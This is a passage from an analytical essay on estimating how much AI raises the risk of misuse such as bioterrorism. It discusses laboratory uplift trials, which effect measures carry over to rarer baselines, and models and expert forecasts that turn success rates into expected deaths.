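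There is little other controlled laboratory evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos pilot, reported a first-attempt ratio of 3, compared with 0.79 in the larger trial. These ratios point in opposite directions, but the pilot's interval for the risk difference, from −16 to 73 points, contains the larger trial's entire interval. Because the pilot had only ten people and used a different task, its result neither confirms nor contradicts the later one.

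A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), gives a stronger reason to expect different results from newer models. They examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks, focusing on how participants chose components for the cloning task, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. But many of them had also requested wrong components, and only 29 used a workable combination of components and method in their last attempt. Twelve people passed the task, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. Poor advice from the models may therefore explain failures that others had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill.

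Suppose better advice had given all 60 people a workable plan, and 41% of them had passed. The AI group would then have had about 25 successes, or 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. The AI group's 2.8-point deficit would have become a lead of about 14 points, and the ratio would have risen from 0.85 to about 1.8. This calculation is optimistic because people who chose the wrong components might also have failed at the laboratory work.

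Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts, so they think future trials could find greater uplift. A new trial would need about 150 people in each group, twice as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14-point gain on the cloning task.

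## Carrying a trial result over to people and tasks with a different success rate

Even a trial with thousands of participants would measure uplift on a harmless substitute for the real task. Researchers choose substitutes that some people can finish in a few weeks, so perhaps 5% of the control group succeeds. The share of people who could complete the real task unaided is probably far smaller. To apply the trial's result to the real task, an assessor has to assume that some measure of the effect stays the same when the baseline success rate changes, a property known as **portability**.

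Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 15% in a trial, and 0.1% of people could complete the real task without AI. The table shows the prediction under each assumption.

| Measure assumed constant | Value in the trial | Real success rate with AI | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk ratio | 3 | 0.30% | 0.20 points |
| Odds ratio | 3.35 | 0.33% | 0.23 points |
| Risk difference | 10 points | 10.1% | 10.0 points |
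| Failure ratio | 0.895 | 10.6% | 10.5 points |

The largest gain is about fifty times the smallest. A bigger trial would not narrow this range, because every row already takes the trial's success rates as exact, with no sampling error. At low baselines, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, and the failure ratio adds almost the same number of successes as the risk difference, so in practice the assessor is choosing between multiplying the baseline success rate and adding to it.

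To estimate a patient's risk with treatment, doctors usually multiply the patient's risk without treatment by the published risk ratio. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) describe this practice in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* and add that it works only if the ratio is the same in the patient's group as in the trial. For AI, whether the ratio is the same across people and tasks depends on how the AI helps.

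### Easing one step in a chain

Most dangerous undertakings require several things to go right in turn. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of N independent steps, all of which an actor must pass. The chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power, and powerful actors are rare. The chance of passing the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step:

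P = q1 × q2 × … × qN

If AI triples q1, the chance of passing the first step, and does nothing for the other steps, it also triples P, the chance of completing them all, however hard the other steps are. Suppose the trial tests one step of the real task, which 5% of people pass without AI and 15% pass with it, and 2% of those who pass would also complete the remaining steps. Then 0.1% (5% × 2%) complete the whole task without AI, and 0.3% (15% × 2%) complete it with AI. The risk ratio is still 3, but the gain falls from 10 percentage points to 0.2 because only 2% of the additional people who pass the tested step complete the rest.

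As with milestones, the ratio would be smaller if the people who pass the step only because of AI did worse on the remaining steps. If only 1% of them finished, the ratio would fall to 2.

If nobody can pass one step, with or without AI, nobody completes the undertaking, however much AI helps with the other steps. The risk difference is then zero and the risk ratio is undefined. An assessor who assumed a constant difference would have predicted that 10% of people could do something impossible. More generally, the success rate for the whole chain can't exceed the rate for its hardest step. If AI leaves one step at 1 in 10,000 and makes all the others certain, at most 1 person in 10,000 succeeds. Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on actors. A rough estimate of AI's effect on that step may therefore be more useful than a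 precise estimate for an easier one. If AI makes a previously impossible step possible, the ratio for the whole undertaking is infinite, and trials of the other steps would not detect this.

AI may also help with several steps. In the pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues, AI increased the success rate on a typical laboratory task about 1.4-fold. If the same increase applied to each of three independent steps, the chance of completing all three would rise about 2.7-fold (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4).

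| Unaided success at each step | All three, unaided | All three, with AI | Gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 points |
| 30% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 12.5% | 34.3% | 21.8 points |
| 80% | 51.2% | impossible | none |

The last row fails because 1.4 times 80% is more than 100%. The upper limit of Hong and colleagues' estimate, 2.62, would compound to an 18-fold increase if it applied at every step. But the effect doesn't compound in their own model, which gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, slightly less than the 1.42 for one typical task. AI's effect varied from task to task, and people who can pass all three tend to be skilled enough that AI can't multiply their chances by much.

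A ratio measured on one step can still be far too low for the whole chain. In the opening example, if the real task had three steps, each with a 10% unaided success rate, and AI tripled the rate at every step, overall success would rise from 0.1% to 2.7%. Applying the one-step ratio to the whole chain would give only 0.3%.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) applies the chain model to AI, using six steps that each have a probability of success with AI and another without it. Its illustrative ratings put the chance of success high for the three steps that involve planning and information, and low for the two that involve laboratory work. It concludes that AI's effect on the later steps may matter more. The arithmetic supports this, because AI can increase a 90% chance by at most a ninth but could multiply a 5% chance by as much as 20. The paper gives no numbers for AI's effect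 because the data to estimate it did not exist. It also assumes that AI can't reliably replace a step or make a later one unnecessary, which is a judgement about the tools of 2024. If AI did remove a step that 10% of people pass, overall success would rise tenfold. Sandberg and Nelson find that as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely source of an attack.

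### Rescuing people who would have failed

The failure ratio is constant if AI rescues a fixed share of the people who would otherwise fail, whatever would have stopped them. In the trial, 95 of every 100 people would have failed alone, and AI got 10 of them through, or 10.5%. If r is the share rescued, then:

p1 = p0 + r × (1 − p0)

In the real task, 999 of every 1,000 people would fail without AI. If AI enables 10.5% of them to succeed, that adds about 105 successes to the one that would have happened anyway.

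An AI agent that carries out the entire task itself could work this way. If it completes a task in 10.5% of attempts no matter who gives it instructions, the failure ratio would carry over from skilled to unskilled people attempting the same task. It would not carry over to a harder task unless the agent completed that task just as often. An assessor therefore needs to know why the real baseline is lower. Less capable people and a harder task can both reduce it from 5% to 0.1%, but only the harder task might also reduce the agent's success rate.

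A constant risk difference is harder to explain, because AI would have to add the same number of successes no matter how many people would have failed without it. This hardly matters when unaided success is rare, since nearly everyone would fail without AI.

### Raising skill

Suppose a person's chance of success depends on the gap between their skill, s, and the task's difficulty, d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

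This is the logistic curve, so adding a fixed amount b to everyone's skill multiplies their odds of success by e^b. In the example, b is 1.21 and e^b is 3.35. The odds ratio stays the same if people are less skilled or the task is harder, as long as each group contains people of similar skill. In a group of mixed skill, the overall odds ratio differs from e^b because odds ratios are non-collapsible.

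The prediction depends on the shape of the curve. If skill follows a normal distribution instead of a logistic one, the rise from 5% to 15% is a shift of 0.61 standard deviations. The same shift raises a 0.1% success rate to 0.65%, about twice the logistic prediction. The prediction also depends on how many steps require the skill. If the real task has three steps with a 10% chance each, and AI produces the logistic shift on all of them, each chance rises to 27% and overall success rises from 0.1% to 2.0%. An AI system that makes people generally more capable could therefore raise the success rate well above the 0.3% predicted by multiplying by the trial's ratio, but well below the 10% predicted by adding the trial's difference.

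### Sheps's rule and its limits

Sheps, whose 1958 paper asked whether to count successes or failures, proposed that if a treatment makes an event less likely, we should compare the shares of people who have the event, and if it makes the event more likely, the shares who don't. AI makes success more likely, so under her rule we should use the failure ratio, which gives the 10.6% prediction. Huitfeldt (2022) writes in *Mindel C. Sheps* that researchers have repeatedly rediscovered versions of her idea, but few clinicians or epidemiologists know it.

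Huitfeldt and colleagues use severe allergic reactions to penicillin to show how the failure ratio could stay the same when baselines differ. Some people have traits that make penicillin enough to trigger a reaction. Assume that penicillin never prevents a reaction, and that people with these traits are no more likely than others to react to something else. Then, among people who would otherwise have had no reaction, penicillin causes one in the share who have the traits. If that share is 1%, the failure ratio is 0.99, however common other allergies are. Two countries with different baselines but the same share of susceptible people would therefore have the same failure ratio. *The Choice of Effect Measure for Binary Outcomes*, an earlier paper by Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), similarly defines effects by the proportion of people whose outcome the treatment changes.

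The choice of which ratio to hold constant can greatly change a patient's predicted risk. An Israeli study found that a COVID-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. For a patient with an unusually high baseline risk of 1%, a constant risk ratio predicts a 3.2% risk after vaccination. Holding the study's failure ratio of 0.999973 constant instead predicts 1.0027%. Huitfeldt and colleagues find the lower figure much more realistic, though they acknowledge that susceptibility to the vaccine could be related to baseline risk. The failure ratio predicts the lower risk here because the patient's baseline is higher than the study's. In misuse assessments, the real baseline is lower than the trial's, so a constant failure ratio predicts a higher risk than a constant risk ratio does.

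The rule applies only if AI access is enough for some people to succeed, whatever other obstacles they face. Huitfeldt and colleagues make an exception for death from any cause, because a treatment that prevents one cause of death does not prevent unrelated ones. Failure at a long task is similar, because someone who gets past one obstacle with AI can still fail at the next.

They also describe a mechanism that would keep the risk ratio constant when a treatment raises risk, in which going without the treatment is enough to prevent the event in some people. This is absurd for penicillin, since it would require a gene that protects people from every allergy as long as they avoid penicillin. But it is ordinary in a chain of required steps, where a person who can't pass one step without AI will fail without it, however good they are at the other steps. The theory behind Sheps's rule therefore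 supports a constant risk ratio when AI eases one step, and a constant failure ratio when AI does the whole job.

### What comparisons of medical trials can settle

The argument from mechanism can be checked against evidence from medicine, where thousands of trials have tested the same treatments in groups with different baseline rates. *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis* (Deeks, 2002) compared the measures across 551 systematic reviews. Risk ratios and odds ratios varied less between trials than risk differences did, and on average neither ratio varied more than the other. In a second sample of 114 meta-analyses, treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had the largest absolute benefits where that outcome was most common, which is what a constant risk ratio for the bad outcome would produce.

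How this result applies to AI depends on which outcome the assessor treats as bad. If it is success at a dangerous task, AI causes it, so the finding about prevention doesn't apply. If it is a participant's failure, AI prevents it, and the finding supports using the failure ratio. Deeks recommends combining such evidence with informed debate about how the treatment's benefit should change with the baseline, partly because most meta-analyses contain too few trials to identify the best measure.

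Shrier, Poole and VanderWeele, in *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, dispute the evidence against the risk difference. The surveys behind that evidence often count how many times a statistical test rejects a constant effect, and the test may be better at detecting variation on one scale than on another. In one of their simulations, a treatment does nothing in one population, where 20.6% of people recover either way, and raises recovery from 27% to 46% in another. The effect therefore varies on every scale. With 75 people per group, the test detects the variation 47% of the time using risk differences and 35% using odds ratios. In other examples, the test detects variation more often using odds ratios.

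Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, tried to avoid this problem by estimating the amount of variation in 64,929 meta-analyses using I², the estimated share of the variation between trials that chance does not explain. I² was zero for 48% of the risk differences and about 56% of the risk ratios and odds ratios. The risk difference had a noticeably higher I² than the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses and a noticeably lower one in 10% to 15%. Zhao and colleagues offer this as supporting evidence rather than proof, since I² is uncertain, especially with few trials or rare events.

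This is some reason to doubt that a 10-point gain would hold if the baseline fell from 5% to 0.1%, but a weak one, because drugs and AI systems help people in different ways. Epidemiologists commonly teach that relative measures are for judging causes and absolute measures are for judging impact, but this advice doesn't imply that either measure will stay constant when the baseline changes. In *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, Poole traces both halves of the advice to a single 1959 paper and complains that teachers pass them on without critical reflection.

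### The argument over the odds ratio

Doi and colleagues want to abandon the risk ratio, and argue that the odds ratio measures the effect independently of the baseline. They derive this from Bayes' theorem by working backwards from the outcome. In their invented example, 77% of people with lung cancer and 58% of people without it smoke heavily, which gives an odds ratio of 2.4. If those two percentages stay the same while lung cancer goes from 10% of the population to 90%, the odds ratio is still 2.4, but the risk ratio falls from about 2.2 to 1.1.

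The calculation is correct, but Bayes' theorem does not guarantee that the 77% and the 58% stay fixed when the disease becomes more common. Holding both fixed is the same as assuming a constant odds ratio. Doi and colleagues also report that, across their 140,620 trials, odds ratios were not associated with how common the outcome was. Those trials tested many different treatments, so the lack of an overall association does not show that any one treatment has the same odds ratio at every baseline rate.

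*Controversy and Debate* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues) identifies portability as the key assumption in this argument and proposes a model that estimates the baseline and the effect together. The reply, *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk*, repeats that researchers should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio and convert the final result into risks only to interpret it. *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu and colleagues, 2021) responds to that defence by calling for realistic models of how effects vary.

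Others defend the odds ratio because it has no upper limit. Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) accept the criticism about statistical tests but think there are also theoretical grounds for expecting the odds ratio to vary less. According to Wang's *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* (2022), they point out that if treatment raises a rate from 27% to 46% in one group, it can't add the same 19 points in a group with a baseline above 81%. Ding and VanderWeele had already made a more general argument in *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015). If you choose both rates for one group and the baseline for another at random, a constant odds ratio always gives a possible value for the remaining rate, while a constant risk ratio does so only 75% of the time.

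Wang replies that this advantage comes from how people choose to describe the rates. With a different set of starting quantities, a constant risk ratio also always gives possible values, and nobody knows which set better reflects nature. A simpler reply for misuse assessments is that impossible rates arise when an assessor applies an increase in success to a higher baseline. When the assessor moves from a 5% baseline down to 0.1%, all four measures give possible success rates, so the odds ratio loses its main mathematical advantage.

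Huitfeldt and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Researchers might match two groups on everything that determines whether treatment changes a person's outcome, hoping to find the same effect in each group and in the two combined. The odds ratio can't be the same in all three unless the treatment has no effect or the groups also have identical success rates. In the earlier example, it was 9 for both trained and untrained participants but 5.4 overall. The skill-shift model, in which the share of people whom AI helps changes with the baseline, could still be right. But an assessor who expects a constant odds ratio needs evidence for something like that model, and can't rely on having recruited people who are equally likely to respond to AI.

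### Separating the baseline from the effect

Colnet and colleagues ask which measures can separate a treatment's effect from the baseline. They prove that among measures whose overall value is an average of the values for subgroups, only the risk difference can do this in general. For yes-or-no outcomes, it does so only at some baselines. They model an exception on Russian roulette, where one bullet in six chambers kills a sixth of the players who would otherwise have lived. The survival ratio is therefore 5/6 whatever the baseline, but the risk difference is 16.5 percentage points if 1% would have died anyway and 6.7 points if 60% would have.

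This result helps most when the real population contains the same kinds of people as the trial but in different proportions. Suppose half the participants are novices, whose success rises from 1% to 3% with AI, and half are biology graduates, whose success rises from 10% to 30%. The overall gain in the trial is 11 percentage points. If 95% of would-be misusers are novices and 5% are graduates, their expected gain is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 20, or 2.9 points. The assessor needs only each group's gain and its share of the real population, and doesn't have to assume that the groups gain equally.

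But the trial must include people like the would-be misusers, attempting a task like theirs. Reweighting participants can't show what AI would add to a task with three more steps than the one tested. Colnet and colleagues' proof therefore doesn't justify applying the 10-point gain unchanged from a task with a 5% unaided success rate to one with a 0.1% rate.

### Matching the assumption to the help

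When AI gives advice on one part of a long physical project, the risk ratio is the best starting point. The assessor should increase it if AI also helps with parts that the trial left out, and cap the project's predicted success rate at that of its hardest step. When AI improves people's general competence, the odds ratio is more suitable, though the risk ratio gives nearly the same answer for a single step if the baseline success rate is low. In both cases, AI could raise the success rate tenfold or twentyfold if it helps at several steps.

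The failure ratio suits an AI agent that can complete a task from start to finish, which is easier to imagine for computer work than for laboratory work. Even then, the ratio should carry over only to less skilled users of the agent on the same task. For a harder task, testing the agent directly is better than extrapolating.

Real systems will mix these kinds of help. An agent might do all the digital work in a project and leave the physical work to a novice with a chatbot. The assessor could then treat the digital part as one step with the same success rate for every user, and multiply that rate by the chance of passing the physical steps. This is more informative than applying any one measure to the whole project.

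### Trials that could test the assumptions

The most direct test is to give one task to people at several skill levels, with a control group and an AI group at each level. If AI raises success from 5% to 15% at one level, the assumptions give different predictions for the AI groups at the other levels.

| Unaided success at another skill level | Constant risk ratio | Constant odds ratio | Constant failure ratio | Constant difference |
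|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3% | 3.3% | 11.4% | 11% |
| 20% | 60% | 46% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | impossible | 77% | 55% | 60% |

If 1% of people succeed unaided, an AI group of 100 would have about 3 successes if AI multiplies success and about 11 if it adds a fixed amount. If 20% succeed unaided, the group would have about 60 successes if the risk ratio stays constant, 46 if the odds ratio does, and about 30 if the risk difference or the failure ratio does. A trial of this size could not separate the last two measures, but assessors seldom need to, because the two give similar answers when success is rare. Results from more skilled people help distinguish the risk ratio from the odds ratio, while results from the least skilled can't.

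The cybersecurity trial by Aguirre and colleagues included participants at two skill levels, whose gains were 18 and 5 percentage points. If the gap between those gains is real, it is evidence against assuming that the percentage-point gain is the same at every skill level.

Varying skill doesn't show what happens when the task becomes harder. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people of similar skill to a short or a long version of the task, with AI available for no steps, one step or all steps. If AI help with one step multiplies the success rate on both versions by the same factor, that would support the chain model. Comparing AI for one step with AI for all steps would show whether the gains compound. Researchers could also check whether people who pass a step with AI do as well on the next step, without AI, as people who passed the first step unaided.

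None of these trials is likely to reach a baseline as low as 0.1%, where a control group of 1,000 people would average one success. The last part of the extrapolation will still depend on an argument about how AI helps.

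## From a change in success rate to expected harm

Suppose an assessor has settled on success rates for the real task, with and without AI, by extrapolating from a trial. The harm also depends on how many people attempt the task and how much damage each success does. If N people make one attempt each, and a success does C damage on average, the expected harm is N × p0 × C without AI and N × p1 × C with it. Subtracting one from the other gives:

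added expected harm = N × (p1 − p0) × C

This formula uses the risk difference, not the risk ratio. "Expected" means the probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes, so when 0.2 successes are expected, usually nobody succeeds. The formula holds even if the attempts are not independent. If ten people copy the same plan and all succeed or fail together, the expected number of successes stays the same, but bad outcomes become rarer and larger.

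A small difference can still do a lot of harm if enough people try.

| p0 | p1 | Risk ratio | Risk difference | Attempts | Added successes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 points | 10 | 0.2 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.099 points | 1,000 | 0.99 |

The gain in success rate in the second row is a twentieth of the gain in the first, but it adds five times as many successes because there are far more attempts. With only 10 attempts, the same hundredfold increase would add 0.01 successes.

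Ratios can be very misleading about the amount of harm smoking does. In data Poole reproduces from a study of American men, smokers died of lung cancer 10.7 times as often as non-smokers, but of coronary artery disease only 1.7 times as often. Yet smoking was associated with 363 additional deaths from coronary disease per 100,000 men each year, compared with 94 from lung cancer, because coronary disease was so much more common to begin with. Poole suspects that researchers' preference for ratios delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not state unequivocally until 1979.

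### When a ratio is enough

An assessor who already knows the baseline harm can work from the ratio. If H0 is the expected harm without AI, then H0 = N × p0 × C, and the formula becomes:

added expected harm = H0 × (RR − 1)

If some kind of fraud costs victims £20 million a year and AI triples the success rate, the added harm is £40 million a year. Nobody has to estimate the number of attempts, the baseline success rate or the loss per victim, because the £20 million (H0) already reflects all three.

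However, H0 and the ratio must describe the same people. Suppose professionals cause £18 million of the losses and amateurs £2 million, and AI triples the success rate of amateurs only. The added harm is then £4 million.

For the most serious kinds of misuse, there may be no past cases from which to estimate H0. By the rule of three, fifty years without an attack are compatible with a true rate as high as 0.06 attacks a year. Tripling the true rate could therefore add anywhere from almost nothing to 0.12 attacks a year.

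### More attempts, worse damage and repeated tries

The basic formula assumes that AI changes only the success rate. It may also change the number of attempts, from N0 to N1, and the damage per success, from C0 to C1. The general formula is:

added expected harm = N1 × p1 × C1 − N0 × p0 × C0

Suppose 100 people would attempt a task without AI, and AI raises the success rate from 1% to 3%. If the number of attempts stays the same, successes rise from 1 to 3. If AI also doubles the number of attempts, successes rise to 6, an increase of 5. Doubling the attempts alone would have added 1 success, and improving the success rate alone would have added 2. The other 2 come from the higher success rate among the additional people.

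A misuse trial can't measure how many more people would attempt the task because of AI, since the researchers decide how many people attempt it. They also can't assume that these newcomers would do as well as the trial's participants, since people who try only because AI makes a task look easy may be less able or less committed. Some newcomers would otherwise have done harm in another way, and an assessor should subtract that harm. Some attackers won't use AI at all. If only half of them do, and AI affects only the success rate of those who use it, the added harm is half of what the basic formula gives.

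Average damage per success is hard to estimate because a few extreme outcomes can dominate it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, compares several estimates of how many people an epidemic kills. Most of the averages lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers them to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

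Sometimes only the first success matters. Once someone has leaked a secret file, a second leak of the same file does little further damage. Expected harm then depends on the chance of at least one success, which is 1 − (1 − p)^N for N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. As N grows, this chance levels off near 1, while the expected number of successes keeps growing.

| Attempts | At least one success, p = 1% | At least one success, p = 3% | Difference | Added expected successes |
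|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 0.02 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% | 16.7 points | 0.2 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 95.2% | 31.8 points | 2 |
| 300 | 95.1% | 99.99% | 4.9 points | 6 |

The difference peaks at about 39 percentage points, near 54 attempts, and then shrinks because, with more attempts, somebody would probably have succeeded without AI. For very rare events the two calculations agree, since 1 − (1 − p)^N is close to N × p when N × p is small.

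The same formula could describe one person who keeps trying, but a person's attempts are rarely independent. Suppose 10% of people have a 10% chance of success on each try and everyone else has none. The average chance of success is 1% per try, and after ten tries 6.5% of people have succeeded, compared with the 9.6% the formula gives.

AI could also increase success by keeping people from giving up, an effect that a trial with a fixed schedule would not measure. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, 32% would spend three months and 8% would spend a year. In the survey he uses, the median respondent thought that a science or engineering graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months and a 3.5% chance after six. Just by keeping someone working for the extra three months, an AI system would make success about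 four times as likely, if that person were as able as those who persist without it.

### Experts and novices

Public health officials who must decide whom to protect first have learned to compare groups by differences in risk. This practice rests on the idea of **additive interaction**, which the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman did much to promote. Two causes interact additively if their combined effect on risk, in percentage points, differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* explains that without such interaction, the number of cases does not depend on how often the two causes occur in the same people.

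VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate it with the risk of lung cancer from smoking and asbestos.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% | 0.56 points | 6.1 |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% | 3.55 points | 4.7 |

Asbestos multiplies cancer risk by more among non-smokers, but it causes six times as many additional cancers per person among smokers. It adds 3.55 percentage points to a smoker's risk and 0.56 to a non-smoker's, so the additive interaction is 2.99 percentage points. Officials who can remove asbestos from only some homes should begin with smokers' homes, even though the risk ratio is higher for non-smokers.

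Equal ratios can mislead too. Contraceptive pills multiply the risk of a blood clot by about the same factor in women with and without factor V Leiden, an inherited mutation. But carriers have about seven times the baseline risk of non-carriers, so the pill adds roughly seven times as many clots per carrier. VanderWeele and Knol warn that carriers could wrongly conclude from the constant ratio that the mutation doesn't matter when they choose a contraceptive. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes a 2007 guideline for observational studies that describes a consensus in favour of the additive scale for public health and clinical decisions.

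Now let AI triple the success rates of a few experts and many novices.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who attempt the task | 50 | 50,000 |
| Success without AI | 10% | 0.01% |
| Success with AI | 30% | 0.03% |
| Risk difference | 20 points | 0.02 points |
| Added successes | 10 | 10 |

The two groups add the same number of successes because both started with 5 and have the same ratio. The difference per person matters if a developer can restrict access for only some people. Denying AI to all 50 experts would prevent 10 successes, while denying it to 50 of the novices would prevent 0.01. A developer would still have to weigh this against the legitimate work that experts do with AI.

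The groups also differ in how many successes AI could add. It could add at most 45 among the experts, even if it made all of them succeed, but almost 50,000 among the novices. A gain of one percentage point would add half a success among the experts and 500 among the novices. This is a good reason to run trials on novices, even if experts currently account for much of the danger.

### The share of successes due to AI

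Of the people who succeed with AI, some would have succeeded without it. Epidemiologists call the remaining share the **attributable fraction**:

attributable fraction = (p1 − p0) / p1 = 1 − 1 / RR

If p0 is the success rate without AI and p1 is the rate with it, the increase as a share of the aided rate is (p1 − p0)/p1. This share is 75% for a rise from 1% to 4%, and about 4% for a rise from 50% to 52%. For any fixed p1 above zero, however small, it approaches 100% as p0 approaches zero.

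If a person with AI access commits a crime, a court or regulator deciding who is responsible may want to know whether the crime would have happened without AI. An attributable fraction above one half, which requires a risk ratio above 2, means that it probably would not have. The fraction is exact only if AI never causes anyone to fail. In the rise from 1% to 4%, if bad advice from AI had stopped everyone who could have succeeded alone, all of the successes would have depended on AI, rather than three-quarters of them. The fraction also describes an average person in the AI group, so what a particular offender knew and asked the system would be better evidence about that offender.

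The attributable fraction does not measure the amount of harm. If AI raises the success rate from zero to one in a million and 100 people try, AI is responsible for every success (an attributable fraction of 100%), but the expected number of successes is 0.0001. If AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40% among 100 people, the attributable fraction is 50%, but the expected number of successes rises by 20.

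### The GovAI model of bioterrorism

Righetti's model extends the basic formula to one threat: an individual or a group of up to five people who make a known virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. It multiplies six quantities: the number of people with enough education and money, the share of them who could do the laboratory work, the share of those who could overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the yearly chance that such a person tries, the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic, and the number of deaths per epidemic.

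His main scenario begins with a trial in which AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory work. AI also helps people produce plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The table gives his central inputs, with arrows showing where AI changes them.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
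| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could overcome the other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Yearly attempts per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Righetti puts the chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic at 20% and the average toll at 2.5 million deaths. In his simulations, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual probability of an epidemic rises sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The probability rises by a smaller factor because the increase is only twofold for biology PhDs, who account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk on these inputs.

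Multiplying the central inputs step by step shows where the increase comes from. The totals differ slightly from those of the simulations.

| Changes made so far | Annual probability of an epidemic |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.16% |
| Graduates gain 10 points in the laboratory | 0.47% |
| PhDs and others also gain in the laboratory | 0.68% |
| Graduates and others also try twice as often | 1.13% |

Only about a third of the increase comes from the 10-point gain that the imagined trial would measure. The largest part comes from Righetti's assumption that people will try more often once they know that AI improves their chances. On its own, this change would raise the baseline only from 0.16% to 0.20%. It has a much larger effect here because many more people have become capable, another case of additive interaction. Righetti stresses this point too. In his model, raising graduates' laboratory success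 to 10% keeps expected deaths below 10,000 a year, but the figure would exceed 100,000 if one in a million of the capable graduates also tried each year.

In a second scenario, AI or other tools also help people find more dangerous viruses, but the number of capable people stays at 981,000. Expected deaths still rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, because Righetti assumes that the chance of an epidemic rises to 30% and the average toll to 10 million. A trial that only counted successes would not detect this increase.

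Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year at baseline and 14,000 in the main scenario, and values the additional 12,000 at about $100 billion. But these death figures are the medians of his simulations, and expected harm is a mean. The 90% range for the baseline runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths, and the long upper tail raises the mean above the median. If the simulated values follow a log-normal curve, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about four times the median in both cases. The increase would still be sevenfold, but the added harm would be closer to 50,000 deaths a year.

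Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates of the annual probability were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% in the main scenario, with 2,000 and 8,000 expected deaths respectively. This agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's reasoning, which he acknowledges may have anchored them.

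### Forecasts of the final risk

Another approach is to ask people directly for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then assuming that AI had reached certain capabilities.

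| Assumption | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---:|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is a fivefold increase, or 1.2 percentage points. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, that adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds.

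These differences can't be attributed to the named capability alone, because an AI that matches virologists on a test is probably also better at much else, and respondents may have allowed for that. People also may not hold such conditional forecasts firmly. Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the forecasts were right, the estimated risk should then have risen towards 1.5%. Yet when the institute surveyed 77 people for its later study of the 2025 laboratory trial, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The respondents were different and the definition of an outbreak was slightly broader, so the comparison is only suggestive.

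The later survey is more useful for connecting a trial to harm because the Forecasting Research Institute asked how hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial would change the forecasts. If 5% of participants succeeded without AI and 25% with it, the median forecast of annual outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. In both cases, each additional percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of annual risk, roughly as the basic formula predicts.

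The fivefold increase in success only slightly more than doubles the forecast risk. If all the baseline risk came from people like the trial's participants, the risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5%. The forecast of 0.7% would fit if about a third of the baseline risk came from people whom AI helps this much. The rest could come from experts and from laboratory accidents, which the survey's definition includes.

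### Whether the inputs are too uncertain

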